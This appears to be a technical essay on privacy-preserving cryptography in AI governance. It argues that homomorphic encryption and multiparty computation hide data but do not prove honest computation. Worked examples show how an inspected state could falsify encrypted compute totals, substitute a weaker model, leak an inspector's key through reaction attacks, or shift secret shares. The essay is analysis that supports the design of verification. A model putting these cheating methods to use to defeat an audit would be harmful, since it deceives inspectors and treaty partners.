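# Confusing confidentiality with verifiability in privacy-preserving AI governance proposals

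## Secrecy and honest computation are separate guarantees

AI governance covers the laws, audits and treaties that governments and others use to try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on checking, as when an auditor wants to know what a model can do or a treaty partner wants to know how much computing power a rival has used for training. The inspected party usually regards the answer, or the data behind it, as a trade or state secret.

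Proposals for such checks often involve cryptographic methods, either homomorphic encryption (HE), which lets a computer calculate on data that stay encrypted, or secure multiparty computation (MPC), which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is HE that allows any computation.

In their basic forms, both methods hide data during a computation. They do not prove that anyone ran the agreed computation or used the right data. A proposal confuses confidentiality with verifiability if it treats hiding the data as proof that the computation was done correctly.

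### Two cases

Suppose that State A has promised to use less than 20 units of compute, the processing its chips do for AI. Its three data centers used 6, 9 and 12 units, a total of 27, so A has broken its promise. State B wants to check the total, but A refuses to disclose the figure for each site because the figures would help B work out where the important projects are. Call this the compute case. A is the Prover, the party whose compliance is in question, and B is the Verifier, the party that A must convince.

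In the test case, B holds a list of secret test questions and A holds a secret model. B wants to know how the model scores on the questions, perhaps because they test for a dangerous skill. If A reads the questions beforehand, it can train the model to do badly on them. If B gets the model's weights, the numbers set by training, it has the model.

### Four properties

Confidentiality means that no party learns more about another's secret data than the agreed output reveals. In the compute case, B learns the total and nothing else about the three sites. A sealed envelope similarly keeps the postman from reading a letter, but it does not affect whether the letter is true.

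Integrity means that the reported output is the result of the agreed computation on the inputs the parties supplied. A supermarket till has integrity because it correctly adds the prices the cashier keys in, even though it shows those prices to the whole queue. If the cashier keys in a wrong price, the till still adds correctly, but the customer gets the wrong total.

A wrong price is a failure of input authenticity, the guarantee that the inputs are the real ones. In the compute case, the real inputs are the true figures for each site, and in the test case, they are the weights of the model that A actually deploys. Authentic inputs don't guarantee a correct result, since a bookkeeper who adds up original receipts can still get the sum wrong.

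A computation is verifiable if a party that distrusts whoever ran it can check its integrity and input authenticity for itself. A show of hands in a village hall is verifiable because anyone present can recount, but it is not confidential. A signed public letter is only partly verifiable, because readers can check who signed it and that the text hasn't changed since, but the signature doesn't show that what it says is true. An accountant who adds up the books honestly and then shreds them has computed with integrity, but nobody else can verify the result.

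A has two simple ways to cheat in the compute case. It can compute 27 from the true figures but report 18, which breaks integrity. Or it can enter invented figures of 4, 6 and 8 and report their correctly computed total of 18, which breaks input authenticity but leaves integrity intact. In both cases, B sees a false total that is under the limit and learns nothing about the sites, so confidentiality is fully preserved.

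### Which adversary a protocol is secure against

Cryptographers prove a protocol secure against a particular kind of adversary, so what "secure" means depends on the kind. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. A malicious adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way.

*SoK* (De Viti, Anand et al., 2025), a survey of MPC protocols, defines confidentiality and output integrity as separate properties. It notes that in the semi-honest model "integrity is guaranteed by assumption". The model excludes cheating from the start, so the guarantee doesn't show that cheating would fail. The survey's examples of this model are two classical MPC protocols, Yao's garbled circuits and the Goldreich-Micali-Wigderson protocol. The UN's handbook on privacy-preserving computation (2023) likewise limits the semi-honest adversary to inspecting data, and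 it lists input privacy and output correctness separately.

This is an odd adversary to assume for a treaty. In the compute case, State A mainly wants B to believe a false total, rather than to learn B's secrets. An analysis that assumes A follows the protocol therefore excludes the deception B is worried about.

Some protocols withstand malicious adversaries. De Viti and colleagues define integrity in this setting to mean that either the honest parties obtain the correct output on the joint inputs or the protocol stops because it has detected bad behavior. This requires extra checks on each participant. The definition doesn't require the inputs to be accurate, so 4, 6 and 8 are valid inputs.

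These guarantees hold only while the number of corrupt participants stays below a set threshold. Designs with several servers therefore often assume non-collusion, meaning that certain parties do not pool the information they hold and no single adversary controls them.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

If hiding is not enough, B needs a way to hold A to specific data. The simplest is a commitment, a short value that fixes the data so that nobody can swap them later. *A Zero-Knowledge Proof for the Syndrome Decoding Problem in the Lee Metric* (2025) gives the two standard requirements. A commitment is binding if the Prover cannot change its content before opening it, and hiding if the Verifier can infer nothing about the content from the commitment alone.

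A common way to build one uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string. A could append a long random number to "6, 9, 12" and publish only the hash of the result. Without the random number, if B knew that each site used a whole number of units between 0 and 30, B could hash all 31 × 31 × 31 = 29,791 possible triples on a laptop and find the match almost at once.

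Once A publishes the commitment, A can no longer change its figures, but it could have committed to 4, 6 and 8 in the first place.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man doubts that two balls differ. One is red and the other green, but they are otherwise identical. He holds one ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, swaps the balls or leaves them, and shows them again. His friend, who sees colours, tells him whether he swapped them. They do this 20 times.

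The three properties of a zero-knowledge proof are all visible here.

- Completeness: an honest Prover with a true statement convinces the Verifier. If the balls differ, the friend is right every time.
- Soundness: a cheating Prover with a false statement fails, except with some small probability. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and she guesses right 20 times running with a chance of 1 in 1,048,576.
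- Zero knowledge: the Verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The man hears only "swapped" or "not swapped", which he knew already, and he never finds out which ball is red.

Only the last of these concerns secrecy. Without soundness, the friend could convince him of anything, and he would still learn no secrets.

In the compute case, suppose A has committed to 6, 9 and 12 and tries to prove that the numbers add up to less than 20. They add up to 27, so soundness prevents A from proving it. Now suppose A has committed to 4, 6 and 8 instead. These do add up to less than 20, so A can give a sound proof of the statement while still being in breach of the treaty.

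A sound proof does not guarantee that a claim about the world is true. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) describes a scheme for proving that a hidden system meets a formal specification. A commitment identifies the system, and the proof must show both that a certificate of compliance is valid and that it belongs to the committed system. The paper explicitly warns against confusing the soundness of the method that produces certificates with the soundness of the zero-knowledge proof about them. In the test case, a commitment to the weights would similarly fix which model a proof is about, but it would not show whether A deploys that model.

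The committed data has to be connected to the real world, and a digital signature is one possible way to do that. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature on a new message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study claims about secret data whose truth depends on an outside source (an "oracle"), such as a doctor's judgment or a laboratory test. They prove that no zero-knowledge method works for all claims of this kind, even if the Verifier can run for much longer than the computation it is checking.

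Their example of a drug developer makes the difficulty plain. The developer has a secret molecule and claims that it passes certain laboratory tests. If a prospective partner asks the laboratory to repeat them, the partner has to submit the structure, and the secret is out. If the partner does not ask, it cannot tell the honest developer from one who picked a molecule at random and made up the results. (The theorem itself concerns an idealised oracle whose answers are random.)

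The obstacle goes away if the laboratory signs each result. The developer can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed results that support its claim. But the partner must trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to keep its key private, as Chiesa and colleagues acknowledge. In the compute case, a meter in each of A's data centers could sign readings, and B would have to trust the meter in the same way.

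### One label for several guarantees

Cryptographers define these properties separately, but people confuse them partly because policy papers group all the tools above as "privacy-enhancing technologies", or PETs. The British government's CDEI, in its guide to the subject, defines a PET as any technical method that protects the privacy or confidentiality of sensitive information, so a tool qualifies because of what it hides.

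In *Emerging Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, a report for the OECD, Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds (2023) concede that the term "privacy-enhancing technologies" has never had a universally accepted definition. Their working definition covers tools that protect confidentiality "and in some cases also the integrity and availability" of data, but their taxonomy does not group tools by whether they offer these additional protections. It puts homomorphic encryption (HE) and multi-party computation (MPC) under "encrypted data processing", along with trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is an isolated area of a chip that can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the code loaded in it.

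The report classifies zero-knowledge proofs as "data obfuscation", alongside anonymisation and synthetic data. It describes the tools in this group as altering data, adding noise or removing identifying details. A zero-knowledge proof need not do any of these things, and the report's own example, proving one's age without showing a document, is a case of verification. An OECD (2024) background note for a workshop on PETs and AI moved MPC to "federated and distributed analytics" but kept zero-knowledge proofs under "data obfuscation".

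Standards bodies recognize the difference between secrecy and honest computation. NIST, the American standards institute, classes zero-knowledge proofs as "privacy-enhancing cryptography" and says they also help establish correct behavior in other protocols, including MPC. The ISO/IEC (2026) standard on zero-knowledge proofs presents them as a means of preserving privacy and lists completeness and soundness among their properties. But a policymaker who reads only the category names will not learn that one tool in the category can expose cheating while another, in its basic form, cannot.

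Other terms are equally ambiguous. "Secure" can mean secure against an eavesdropper, a semi-honest participant or a malicious one. OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy‑enhancing technologies* calls PETs "critical tools for building trust", which might mean trust that a partner will not see one's data or trust that the partner's answer is right. "Verifiable" is ambiguous too. South (2025), in the MIT doctoral thesis *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, treats privacy and verifiability as separate properties but points out that confidentiality can itself be verified, for instance when a customer checks that an AI company keeps data private. A system could be verifiable in that sense without helping State B check the total.

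Hiding data can even make checking harder. Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds observe that an organisation processing encrypted data may be unable to "see" what feeds into its models, and so may struggle to ensure the data are accurate.

### The structured-transparency framework

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, offer a vocabulary that avoids most of the confusion between confidentiality and verifiability. They define structured transparency as a system that enforces predetermined rules about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. They divide the task into five components, illustrate each with the example of a mailed letter, and discuss the tools for each separately.

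| Component | In the letter | Tools that Trask and colleagues name | In the compute case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | HE, MPC, secure enclaves (a form of TEE) and others | B does not see 6, 9 and 12 |
| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive details out of the letter | Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise | B cannot work back from the result to the sites |
| Input verification | The signature | Signatures, public-key infrastructure, zero-knowledge proofs, input-privacy tools with active security | The figures come from a source B trusts |
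| Output verification | The wax seal | None by name | Someone really added the figures |
| Flow governance | A safe with a combination lock | MPC | A and B both control who may change the procedure |

"Active security" here means security against malicious adversaries, so the framework does give MPC a role in verification, but only in its stronger form.

Input privacy is close to confidentiality as defined above. Output privacy concerns the choice of what to reveal. Suppose B already knows from other sources that two of the sites used 6 and 9 units. B can then work out from the total of 27 that the third site used 12, however good the cryptography is. If the parties had agreed to reveal only whether the total was under 20, B would have learned only that the third site used at least 5.

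Output verification corresponds to integrity. Input verification corresponds less exactly to input authenticity, since it can mean only confirming where a figure came from. If A signs a false figure, B can still confirm that it came from A.

Not every use needs all five components. Trask and colleagues discuss smart meters that send household energy data to a company for analysis. They argue that nobody involved has an incentive to falsify the data or the computation, so input and output privacy with some flow governance would probably suffice. This seems right, and it explains why tools that only hide data can serve hospitals or power companies well. Such tools would not be enough for State A, which has a strong incentive to falsify.

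Bluemke, Collins and colleagues apply the framework to AI audits in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023). They add the "edit problem", in which whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. For example, a model may change between its audit and its release.

Their discussion of outside evaluations closely matches the test case. Input privacy would let B run its questions on A's model without obtaining a copy. Input verification would show which version A had used. They write that where the parties compete, output verification could confirm that the model's owner ran exactly the evaluation requested and did not alter its code. The paper again lists HE and MPC under input privacy. It doesn't name a specific tool for output verification either, which is what B would need to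 catch a false score.

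## Homomorphic encryption: what it hides and what a dishonest server can change

When a server computes on data encrypted with homomorphic encryption (HE), the result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Pascal Paillier published one of the simplest schemes in 1999. It can add encrypted numbers but not multiply them together, and addition is enough for the compute case.

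### Adding up A's compute in encrypted form

Suppose B publishes an encryption key and keeps the matching secret key. Each of A's three data centers has a meter that B trusts. The meters encrypt their readings with B's public key and send the ciphertexts (the encrypted numbers) to a server that A runs. The server combines them into one ciphertext and sends only that to B. B should learn the total but not the figure for each site. Since the meters report correctly, only the server's addition can go wrong.

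The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. Here n = 35 = 5 × 7. Real keys run to hundreds of digits, so that nobody else can find the primes. Ciphertexts are remainders after division by n², which is 1,225. To encrypt a reading m, a meter picks a random number r and computes

(1 + 35m) × r³⁵ mod 1225,

where "mod 1225" means the remainder after division by 1,225.

If r is always 1, the second factor drops out, and the readings 6, 9 and 12 encrypt to 211, 316 and 421. Fixing r at 1 removes all secrecy, because anyone can subtract 1, divide by 35 and get the reading back. With r = 2 the reading 6 would encrypt to 123, and with r = 3 it would encrypt to 677. To decrypt 123, B raises it to the power 12, which cancels r and leaves 71. B subtracts 1 and divides by 35 to get 2, then multiplies by 3 to get 6. B can work out the 12 and the 3 only because it knows the primes 5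 and 7.

With r = 1 again, A's server multiplies 211, 316 and 421 and takes the remainder, 946. Multiplying ciphertexts adds the readings because

(1 + 35a) × (1 + 35b) = 1 + 35(a + b) + 1225ab,

and the last term vanishes in the remainder. B decrypts 946 to 27 and sees that A has broken the treaty.

Now suppose that A cheats. Before sending the result, its server multiplies 946 by 876, an encryption of −10 that anyone can make from the public key. Readings wrap around at 35, so −10 counts as 25, and 1 + 35 × 25 = 876. The new remainder is 596, which B decrypts to 17, under the limit of 20.

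B sees no sign of tampering, since an honest total of 17 would also have encrypted to 596. A did not break the encryption or need the secret key. A could also have thrown away the meters' ciphertexts and sent 631, a fresh encryption of 18.

Cryptographers call a ciphertext malleable if someone without the key can change what it decrypts to in a predictable way. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) points out that computing on encrypted data requires malleability, and that the same property lets a server run a different computation from the one its client asked for. In the example above, the server multiplies ciphertexts both to perform the honest addition and to commit the fraud.

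Signatures on the meters' ciphertexts do not solve this. No meter produced 946, so no meter can have signed it. B could check the signatures on 211, 316 and 421 and multiply the ciphertexts itself, but B has the decryption key, so it could also decrypt each one and learn 6, 9 and 12, the figures A wanted to hide.

### From addition to any computation

Paillier's scheme also lets a server multiply an encrypted number by a number it knows, but not by another encrypted number. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows both addition and multiplication of encrypted numbers. On single bits, they act as the XOR and AND gates of a computer chip, and any computation can be built from such gates. A server can therefore use FHE to run a neural network on encrypted questions without being able to read them.

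Computing on encrypted data is slow. Modern FHE schemes add a little random noise to every ciphertext. The noise grows with each operation, especially multiplication, and if it grows too large the ciphertext no longer decrypts correctly. The server must therefore keep running extra operations that reduce the noise or slow its growth. *vFHE* (Lou, Santriaji and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown at roughly 10,000 times compared with ordinary computation.

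FHE also lets a dishonest server change a result only when it meets a chosen condition. With Paillier, A could subtract a fixed amount or substitute a number of its own. With FHE, it could run the rule "if the total is 20 or more, return 18; otherwise return the true total" without decrypting anything. If B tested A with made-up readings that add up to 15, B would get 15 back and would not detect the rule.

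### Who holds the key

In the test case, B could hold the key. B encrypts its secret questions, A runs its model on the encrypted questions, and B decrypts the answers. The questions stay secret, but B cannot tell which model produced the answers, so A can run a weaker one.

Viand and colleagues describe the same problem for commercial AI services. A customer might test a hidden model on questions with known answers, and the provider could later switch to a worse model without the customer noticing. They suggest that the provider commit to the weights before the test and that every later query include a check against that commitment.

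Even a proof that A ran the agreed program would not show that A used the right weights, because the weights are A's private input to that program. Under Viand and colleagues' definition for private inputs, B accepts an answer if *some* set of inputs would have produced it. Their example is a program that multiplies the question by one private number and adds another, a common step in machine learning. If A sets the first number to zero, the answer is always the second number, whatever B asked, and A can still honestly prove that it ran the program.

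Suppose instead that A holds the key. A encrypts its weights and gives them to B, which runs its own questions on them. B knows that the right computation was run on those ciphertexts because B ran it. But the score is encrypted under A's key, so B has to ask A what it is, and A can report a false score.

A can rule out this lie by proving that it decrypted correctly, which takes little computation in Paillier's scheme. Suppose that A holds the key in the compute case and that the meters' random numbers combine to r = 2. B multiplies the ciphertexts and gets 1103. A announces that the total is 27 and reveals r. B encrypts 27 with r = 2, gets 1103 and knows that A told the truth. If A had announced 17, no value of r would have produced 1103, since each ciphertext decrypts to only one number. FHE schemes need more elaborate proofs. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues,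 2026) cites a 2024 design that uses proofs of decryption so that outsiders can check a result only the key holder can read.

This arrangement also puts A's secrets at risk. Before A decrypts the result, it cannot see what B computed. A dishonest B could disguise some of the weights as a score and ask A to decrypt them, so A would also want a proof from B.

Finally, A and B could split the key between them, so that neither can decrypt alone. In the compute case, this removes the dilemma over signatures. The meters can give both states the signed ciphertexts, each state can multiply them, and they can compare results before jointly decrypting the total. This lets B repeat the addition itself, though it cannot read the separate figures. For a large model, however, both states would have to run a very slow computation, and A would have to hand over its weights in encrypted form.

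Decrypting with a joint key also requires the key holders to cooperate. A can refuse to help decrypt a result it expects to be damaging. It can also contribute a false decryption share, unless the protocol makes it prove that its share is correct. Viand and colleagues note that joint decryption is itself a multiparty computation, which the key holders can extend to check the result.

### How a rejected answer can leak the key

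Besides falsifying results, A can use malleability to attack B's secrets, because B has to react when a result looks wrong.

Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, explain the idea with a simple attack that works in small numbers too. Let B's secret key be s = 7, with all arithmetic modulo 1,000. A ciphertext is a pair (a, b), and B decrypts it by computing b − 7a. The pair (123, 888) decrypts to 27. (Real schemes also add noise.)

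To test whether the key is 4, A adds 100 to the first number and 4 × 100 to the second, which gives (223, 288). B decrypts this to 727. B knows that A's sites cannot have used 727 units, so it rejects the result and asks A to run the computation again. A learns from the rejection that the key is not 4. When A tries 7, the two changes cancel, so B decrypts 27 as before and raises no objection. If A knows that the key is a single digit, it needs at most nine tries.

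A real key has thousands of entries, so guessing them all at once is infeasible, and practical attacks test them separately. *vr2FHE* (Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues) describes attacks on two FHE schemes, TFHE and FHEW, that rely on a customer who pays only for correct results and asks for a free rerun when something is wrong. In its example, an encrypted database returns matching rows along with a count of them. The server answers the query honestly but tampers with the count, then learns from whether the customer complains. In one attack, the server uses binary search to recover the exact noise in each ciphertext, then finds the key by solving linear equations. In the other, a single reaction from the customer reveals one bit of the key.

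Bian and colleagues extend this to CKKS, an FHE scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers that suits machine learning. Their attacker sees only whether the client accepts or rejects each result. The attack succeeded in every case they evaluated. It recovered a whole key of 4,096 entries after about 6,800 queries on average, in about 30 seconds, and needed about 109,000 queries for a key of 65,536 entries. The attack randomizes each altered ciphertext, so a client that looks for repeated near-copies will not find them.

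None of this breaks the mathematics behind FHE. Bian and colleagues' attack requires certain public keys that CKKS users often give to a server, and the server must be able to see how the client reacts. The attack fails if the client accepts only ciphertexts that an honest computation could have produced.

The danger to B depends on how often it reacts. Each "accept" or "reject" gives A at most one bit of information, so an inspector that sends a few dozen queries and then changes its key should reveal little. An inspector that runs thousands of encrypted questions under one key could reveal the key, and with it the whole secret test. B cannot solve this by staying silent, because an inspection in which B never objects is of little use.

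A proof of correct computation alone does not stop these attacks. Viand and colleagues observe that a server with private inputs can follow the agreed program exactly but feed in an oversized number, causing the noise to overflow and the client to react. Their design for FHE secure against a malicious server therefore requires the server to prove that its inputs lie within a safe range, as well as that it ran the computation correctly.

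### Three ways to add integrity

Researchers call FHE with such a check verifiable FHE. They have tried authentication codes, cryptographic proofs and attested hardware, which differ greatly in how much computation they add and in what B has to trust.

An authentication code is a short tag that only someone with a secret can make or check. In a homomorphic version, the server can compute on the tags along with the data. Suppose the meters and B share a secret multiplier, 4, and a secret number for each site (5, 11 and 20). Each meter multiplies its reading by 4 and adds its site number, wrapping around at 35, which gives the tags 29, 12 and 33. The meters encrypt the readings and tags under B's key, and A's server adds up each set.

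B decrypts a total of 27 and a combined tag of 4. It computes 4 × 27 + 5 + 11 + 20 = 144. The remainder after dividing by 35 is 4, which matches the tag. If A subtracts 10 from the total, B sees 17 and expects a tag of 34, but finds 4. To hide the change, A would also have to subtract 40 from the tag, but it does not know the multiplier, 4. In a real scheme, the numbers are far too large to guess. Without the site numbers (5, 11 and 20), A could leave out the third site, and the remaining total of 15 would still have a matching tag.

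This works well for the compute case if B trusts the meters, but it does not work for the test case. Viand and colleagues point out that only the client can create tags for new data, so these codes cannot cover inputs that the server supplies, such as A's weights. If B gave A the secret so that A could tag its own weights, A could also forge tags. The codes also have technical limits. In one early construction, checking a tag takes as much work as repeating the computation, and another allows no more than one multiplication in a row.

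Cryptographic proofs can cover A's private inputs. The server proves that it applied the agreed operations to the ciphertexts, usually with a SNARK, a short proof that the client can check quickly. This is hard because most SNARKs work with single numbers in a large number system, whereas FHE works with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients. Cascudo and colleagues put the size of one such polynomial at 100 to 600 kilobytes. The operations that control noise also involve rounding, which is awkward to prove.

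Viand and colleagues measured how long it takes to do a very small task, which is to subtract the server's private number from the client's encrypted one, square the result and apply the necessary noise controls. The table gives the times in seconds, and the four rows after the first are for proof systems.

| Method | One-time setup | Server | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHE without any check | 1.05 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
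| Bulletproofs | none | 8,698 | 576 |
| Aurora | none | 5,028 | 106 |
| Groth16 | 642 | 634 | 0.002 |
| Rinocchio | 57 | 443 | 0.18 |
| Attested hardware | none | 1.26 | not given |

With Groth16, the client's check takes very little computation, but the server needs about 45,000 times as long to make the proof as to do the calculation. Groth16 also needs a setup by a party that both sides trust. This would be a serious obstacle for rival states, although Viand and colleagues suggest that the client and server could run the setup together as a multiparty computation that withstands cheating.

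Later work has made these proofs faster. In *Verifiable FHE via Lattice-based SNARKs*, Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues took 167 seconds to prove that a three-layer approximate neural network had been run correctly on more than 100 ciphertexts, and the client checked the proof in under a second. Cascudo and colleagues tested networks with 30 inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs, each processing 4,096 cases at once. The slowest part of the proof, showing that numbers stay within their permitted ranges, took between 1 minute 24 seconds and 5 minutes 54 seconds on a single processor thread. They estimate their previous method would have needed at least 1 hour 20 minutes for the largest network, even with up to 48 threads.

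These gains are large but still far from what an audit of a modern AI model would need. One of the networks has hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons and about 3,000 weights, while large language models have billions. Cascudo and colleagues estimated some of the other figures from measurements of components, and they have not yet implemented the full verifier. Their proofs are also not yet zero-knowledge. They expect standard techniques to be enough for a server with a proprietary model, which is State A's position in the test case, but they leave that application to future work.

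Huth, Joux and Santato (2025) propose a different scheme, Fherret, which hides the server's computation and is meant to make the result safe to decrypt even if the client's reactions are visible. It adds 4λ encrypted computations for the server and 2λ for the client, where λ is the security level. At the common level of 128, that is 512 for the server and 256 for the client. Both can run them in parallel, but B would need a great deal of hardware if each computation were a run of a large model.

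B may also want to show other states that A cheated. Some schemes make the proof on the underlying data, inside the encryption, which can be faster. Cascudo and colleagues explain that checking such a proof requires decryption, so only the key holder can do it. Other states would have to trust B's report of the result unless B also proved that it had done the check properly.

With attested hardware, the server runs the FHE program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the client checks the attestation. In the table this takes 1.26 seconds, about 90 times as long as unchecked FHE but hundreds of times faster than the fastest proof. In *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, Drean, Jepsen and Suh (2024) report an overhead of 3% for FHE computations and 8% for more complex protocols with their system, Argos, which runs on ordinary processors from 2008 onward.

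FHE and attestation complement each other here. Many attacks on TEEs extract secrets by observing side effects such as timing. Argos keeps all secrets out of the processor and its memory, so these attacks have no secrets to extract. The chip only has to run the right program. But B must trust the chip's maker and the hardware in A's building, which a cryptographic proof would not require.

### Cheap checks that failed

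Because proofs take a lot of computation, several groups proposed hiding test values among the encrypted data instead, so that a server that cheats will probably get a test value wrong. In *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, Cheon and Jang (2025) broke three of these schemes, each time by using the homomorphic encryption itself.

Chatel and colleagues proposed two of the schemes. Viand and colleagues had credited the group's earlier work as the first to handle arbitrary computations efficiently with authentication codes. Chatel and colleagues reported overheads from almost nothing to a two-digit factor, depending on the computation. In one scheme, called replication encoding, the client fills half of the positions in a ciphertext with copies of its real message m and the other half with test values whose results it knows. With four positions, it might encrypt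 (v₁, m, m, v₂) and keep the order secret. It accepts the result if the test values give the expected results and the copies agree.

The server cannot see the order, but it can compare the positions in encrypted form and obtain an encryption of (0, 1, 1, 0), with a 1 wherever a value occurs more than once. It then uses this encrypted pattern to apply the correct function to the test values and an incorrect one to the message. This attack always succeeds with fully homomorphic encryption. In the test case, A could let its real model answer the check questions and a harmless one answer the rest, without learning which were which.

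The other version, polynomial encoding, places the message and a test value on a line. The message is the line's value at 0, and the test value is its value at a secret point α. The server computes on the whole line, and the client checks the result at α. Let F be the honest result and G a false one. Cheon and Jang have the server return

G + (F − G) × Yᵏ,

where Y is the position on the line and the exponent k is one for which every permitted α gives αᵏ = 1. Such an exponent exists because the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 7, for example, the sixth power of every number from 1 to 6 leaves a remainder of 1. At α the formula therefore gives F, and the client's check passes. At 0 the power is 0, and the client reads G. This attack also succeeds every time, and the server learns nothing about α. It does rely on a helper protocol from the original design in which the client keeps the ciphertexts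 from growing too large.

The third scheme, by Albrecht and colleagues, lets a client get the output of a function that depends on the server's secret key, without showing the server the input. To check the server, the client mixes 10 test values with 11 copies each of 105 real inputs. The suggested settings were supposed to give 80 bits of security, meaning a forger would need about 2⁸⁰ attempts. The designers also limited how much the server could compute on a ciphertext, which should have ruled out comparisons like those above.

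Cheon and Jang's server instead uses a pseudo-random filter to select one value in 32 and falsifies only the results for those values. The filter treats all copies of an input the same way, so their results still agree. It has a 72.8% chance of missing all 10 test values and a 96.4% chance of selecting at least one of the 105 real inputs, so the forgery succeeds 70.2% of the time. In the abstract of the published version, Cheon and Jang state that the 80-bit settings provide at most 10 bits of security, or about a thousand attempts.

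Cheon and Jang also consider a repair to replication encoding that uses several secret keys to prevent comparisons. The server can still guess, with a chance of success of at least 1 in about 5,600 for a ciphertext with 4,096 positions. Cryptographers would normally consider that chance too high. The risk of detection might still deter a state that expects severe consequences if caught, provided B can show that a failed check was fraud and not a malfunction.

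The check in Lou and colleagues' blind-hash scheme adds even less overhead. The server took 2,124 milliseconds with it and 2,078 without it. Cheon and Jang do not attack this scheme, but its basic version has a gap. Suppose B's data are 2 and 3, and B's secret multipliers are 1 and 4. B adds a checksum, 1 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 14, and encrypts all three numbers. If A's task is to multiply by 5, it returns 10, 15 and 70, and B confirms that 1 × 10 + 4 × 15 = 70. But if A multiplies everything by 1 instead, B receives 2, 3 and 14, and the check still passes. The checksum detects tampering with individual results, but not the use of the wrong multiplier throughout, and in the test case the multiplier stands for A's model.

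## Multiparty computation: when a participant can falsify the result

With homomorphic encryption, one server does all the computing, whereas secure multiparty computation (MPC) spreads the work over several machines, so B can run part of it itself. In the basic protocols, A can still falsify the result, because it depends on numbers that only A holds, and A can change them before passing them on.

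### Adding and multiplying with shares

Many MPC protocols use additive secret sharing, which splits a secret into random-looking numbers, called shares, that add up to the secret. In the compute case, suppose each of A's three sites has a trusted meter, and all arithmetic wraps around at 101. The first meter reads 6. It picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 40, and sends it to A's server. It sends 67 to B's server, because 40 + 67 = 107, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 101. The other two meters split their readings the same way.

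| | A's share | B's share | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 40 | 67 | 6 |
| Site 2 | 75 | 35 | 9 |
| Site 3 | 90 | 23 | 12 |
| Total | 3 | 24 | 27 |

B learns nothing about the reading from the 67. If the reading had been 50, A's matching share would have been 84, and the meter was just as likely to pick 84 as 40.

To sum the readings, each side adds up its own column. A sends its subtotal, 3, to B. B adds its own subtotal, 24, and gets the total, 27, without having seen any site's reading.

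Multiplication is harder, because the product of two shared numbers includes terms that mix A's shares with B's. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers and their product. The parties hold shares of all three before the computation starts.

In the test case, suppose A's model has a weight of 5 and has to multiply it by 8, a number from B's secret question. The triple is 3, 4 and 12, though neither side knows this. The parties reveal two differences, 5 − 3 = 2 and 8 − 4 = 4. These give away neither the weight nor the question, since the 3 and the 4 could have been any numbers. The product is

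5 × 8 = (3 + 2) × (4 + 4) = 12 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 4.

The only secret numbers here are the triple's 3, 4 and 12. The 3 and the 4 are multiplied only by numbers both sides know, so each side can work on its own shares of the triple. If A's shares are 20, 50 and 70, it computes 70 + 4 × 20 + 2 × 50 + 8 = 258, which is 56 modulo 101. B's shares are 84, 55 and 43, so it computes 43 + 4 × 84 + 2 × 55 = 489, which is 85. The two results add up to 141, which is 40.

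Every multiplication uses up a triple and requires the parties to exchange messages. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications, which is one reason they run slowly under MPC.

### Turning 27 into 17

A's share of the total was 3. Suppose A sends 94 instead, which is 3 − 10 after wrapping around at 101. B adds its share of 24 and gets 118, which wraps around to 17 and is under the limit of 20.

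B has no way to notice, because any number from 0 to 100 could be an honest share, and 94 is as likely as 3. The protocol still meets the semi-honest definition of security, which assumes that A sends the number it is supposed to send. A knows its real total from its own records, so it knows how much to subtract. If B reveals its share first, A doesn't need the records, because once it sees the 24, it can send 95 to produce a total of 18.

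A can also interfere during a computation. When the parties reveal the difference 2 in the multiplication above, A can add 1 to its part. Both parties then continue with 3 and get a product of 48, as if the weight had been 6. A can use the same method to shift values it cannot see. In the test case, it could raise the model's score for whichever answer looks harmless.

The system in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) is open to the same trick. A model's owner and a data owner jointly test whether the model is robust, meaning that no small change to an input, such as slight noise in an image, would change its classification. They compute a safety margin, with each party holding one share of it. The model's owner then sends its share to the data owner, who adds the two shares and treats the model as robust if the margin is above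 zero. If the true margin is −0.02, a dishonest model owner can add 0.05 to its share, so that the data owner gets 0.03 and accepts the model.

Song and colleagues state clearly that they assume semi-honest parties, and they discuss how to upgrade the protocol, so the paper makes no false claim. The "verification" in its title refers to a mathematical property of the network, so a regulator would be wrong to read it as protection against a dishonest developer.

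### Tags under a key that nobody knows

To stop A from shifting its share, the parties can attach a tag to every shared value. The authentication codes for homomorphic encryption also used tags, made with a secret multiplier that B knew, but they could not cover A's own weights. *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, 2012) introduced the SPDZ protocol, which splits the multiplier between the two parties so that neither knows it. They can then jointly tag any input, including A's.

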